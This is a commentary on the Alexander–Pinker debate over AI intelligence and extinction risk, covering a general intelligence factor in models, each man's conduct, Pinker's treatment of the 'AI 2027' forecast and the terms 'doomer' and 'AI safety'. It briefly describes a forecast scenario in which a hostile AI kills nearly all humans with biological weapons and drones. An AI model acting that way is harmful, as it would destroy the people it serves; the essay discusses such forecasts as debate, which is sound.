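Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He reminded Pinker of a 2022 debate about language models that could not add one trophy to two. Alexander had expected larger models to overcome such failures, Pinker had doubted it, and GPT-4 did the sum easily. Alexander also cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which found that one general factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on a given test, so a model that is better than its rivals at grammar will usually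 be better at trivia and programming too.

Alexander illustrated the point with a 2017 spoof paper that claimed to prove no machine could be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions and a snake, for example, is long but not tall. The argument fails because some machines, such as cruise ships, are clearly larger than people.

This is a strong answer to the claim that nobody can speak of more or less intelligence, and Alexander's forecasts since 2022 have been better than Pinker's. But a general factor of intelligence doesn't remove the need for experiments. A model that beat every scientist on every test would still have to wait to see whether patients in a drug trial recovered. How much that would hold back a hostile system is an open question, which the two men can discuss without using the word "doomer".

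They also complained about each other's conduct. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He admitted that debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had proposed one because he wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on stage, ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence, and watch him squirm.

Pinker's objection to this is fair. "Dishonorable" is a judgement of character, and wanting to watch someone squirm doesn't help establish whether he is wrong, even when the wish is partly a joke. Pinker had also apologised for any offence his posts had given, though he denied making personal attacks. Alexander had rightly promised to deal with the arguments before turning to Pinker's own words, but he announced his verdict in his opening paragraphs.

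The first section of Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) is headed "Really? Really?" and begins with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and drones kill the survivors. The passage is a fair choice, since Alexander put his name to the scenario and "doomsday" is an accurate word for it. The detail also makes the scenario sound more likely than it is, because each addition, such as the chemical spray or the sailors on submarines, makes the story more vivid but the exact sequence less probable.

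Pinker correctly reported Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, from one in five to one in three, but Alexander has grounds for complaint about how he presented the timing. Pinker said that Alexander had given no dates, but that the authors' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now". A reader would take this to mean that Alexander expected the world to end by the following December. In the passage Pinker had just quoted, the killing happens in mid-2030. Pinker did add that the authors' median dates were later than 2027, which softens the error but doesn't correct it.

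Alexander has little reason to object to the word "doomer", since he used it in the title of his own post "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)". He has more reason to object to "doom" as a description of his view, because he puts the chance of extinction at one in five and so thinks humanity will probably survive.

The subtitle of Pinker's essay refers to "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". This distinction is helpful if safety means a kind of work and doom means a forecast. An engineer can test models for dangerous behaviour while thinking extinction very unlikely, and someone who is sure that everyone will die may do no safety work. The distinction is much less helpful for sorting people, since many safety researchers took up the work because of the forecast. Assigning them to "doom" rather than "safety" would take the name "AI safety" away from the people who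 adopted it around 2015 because they feared extinction.
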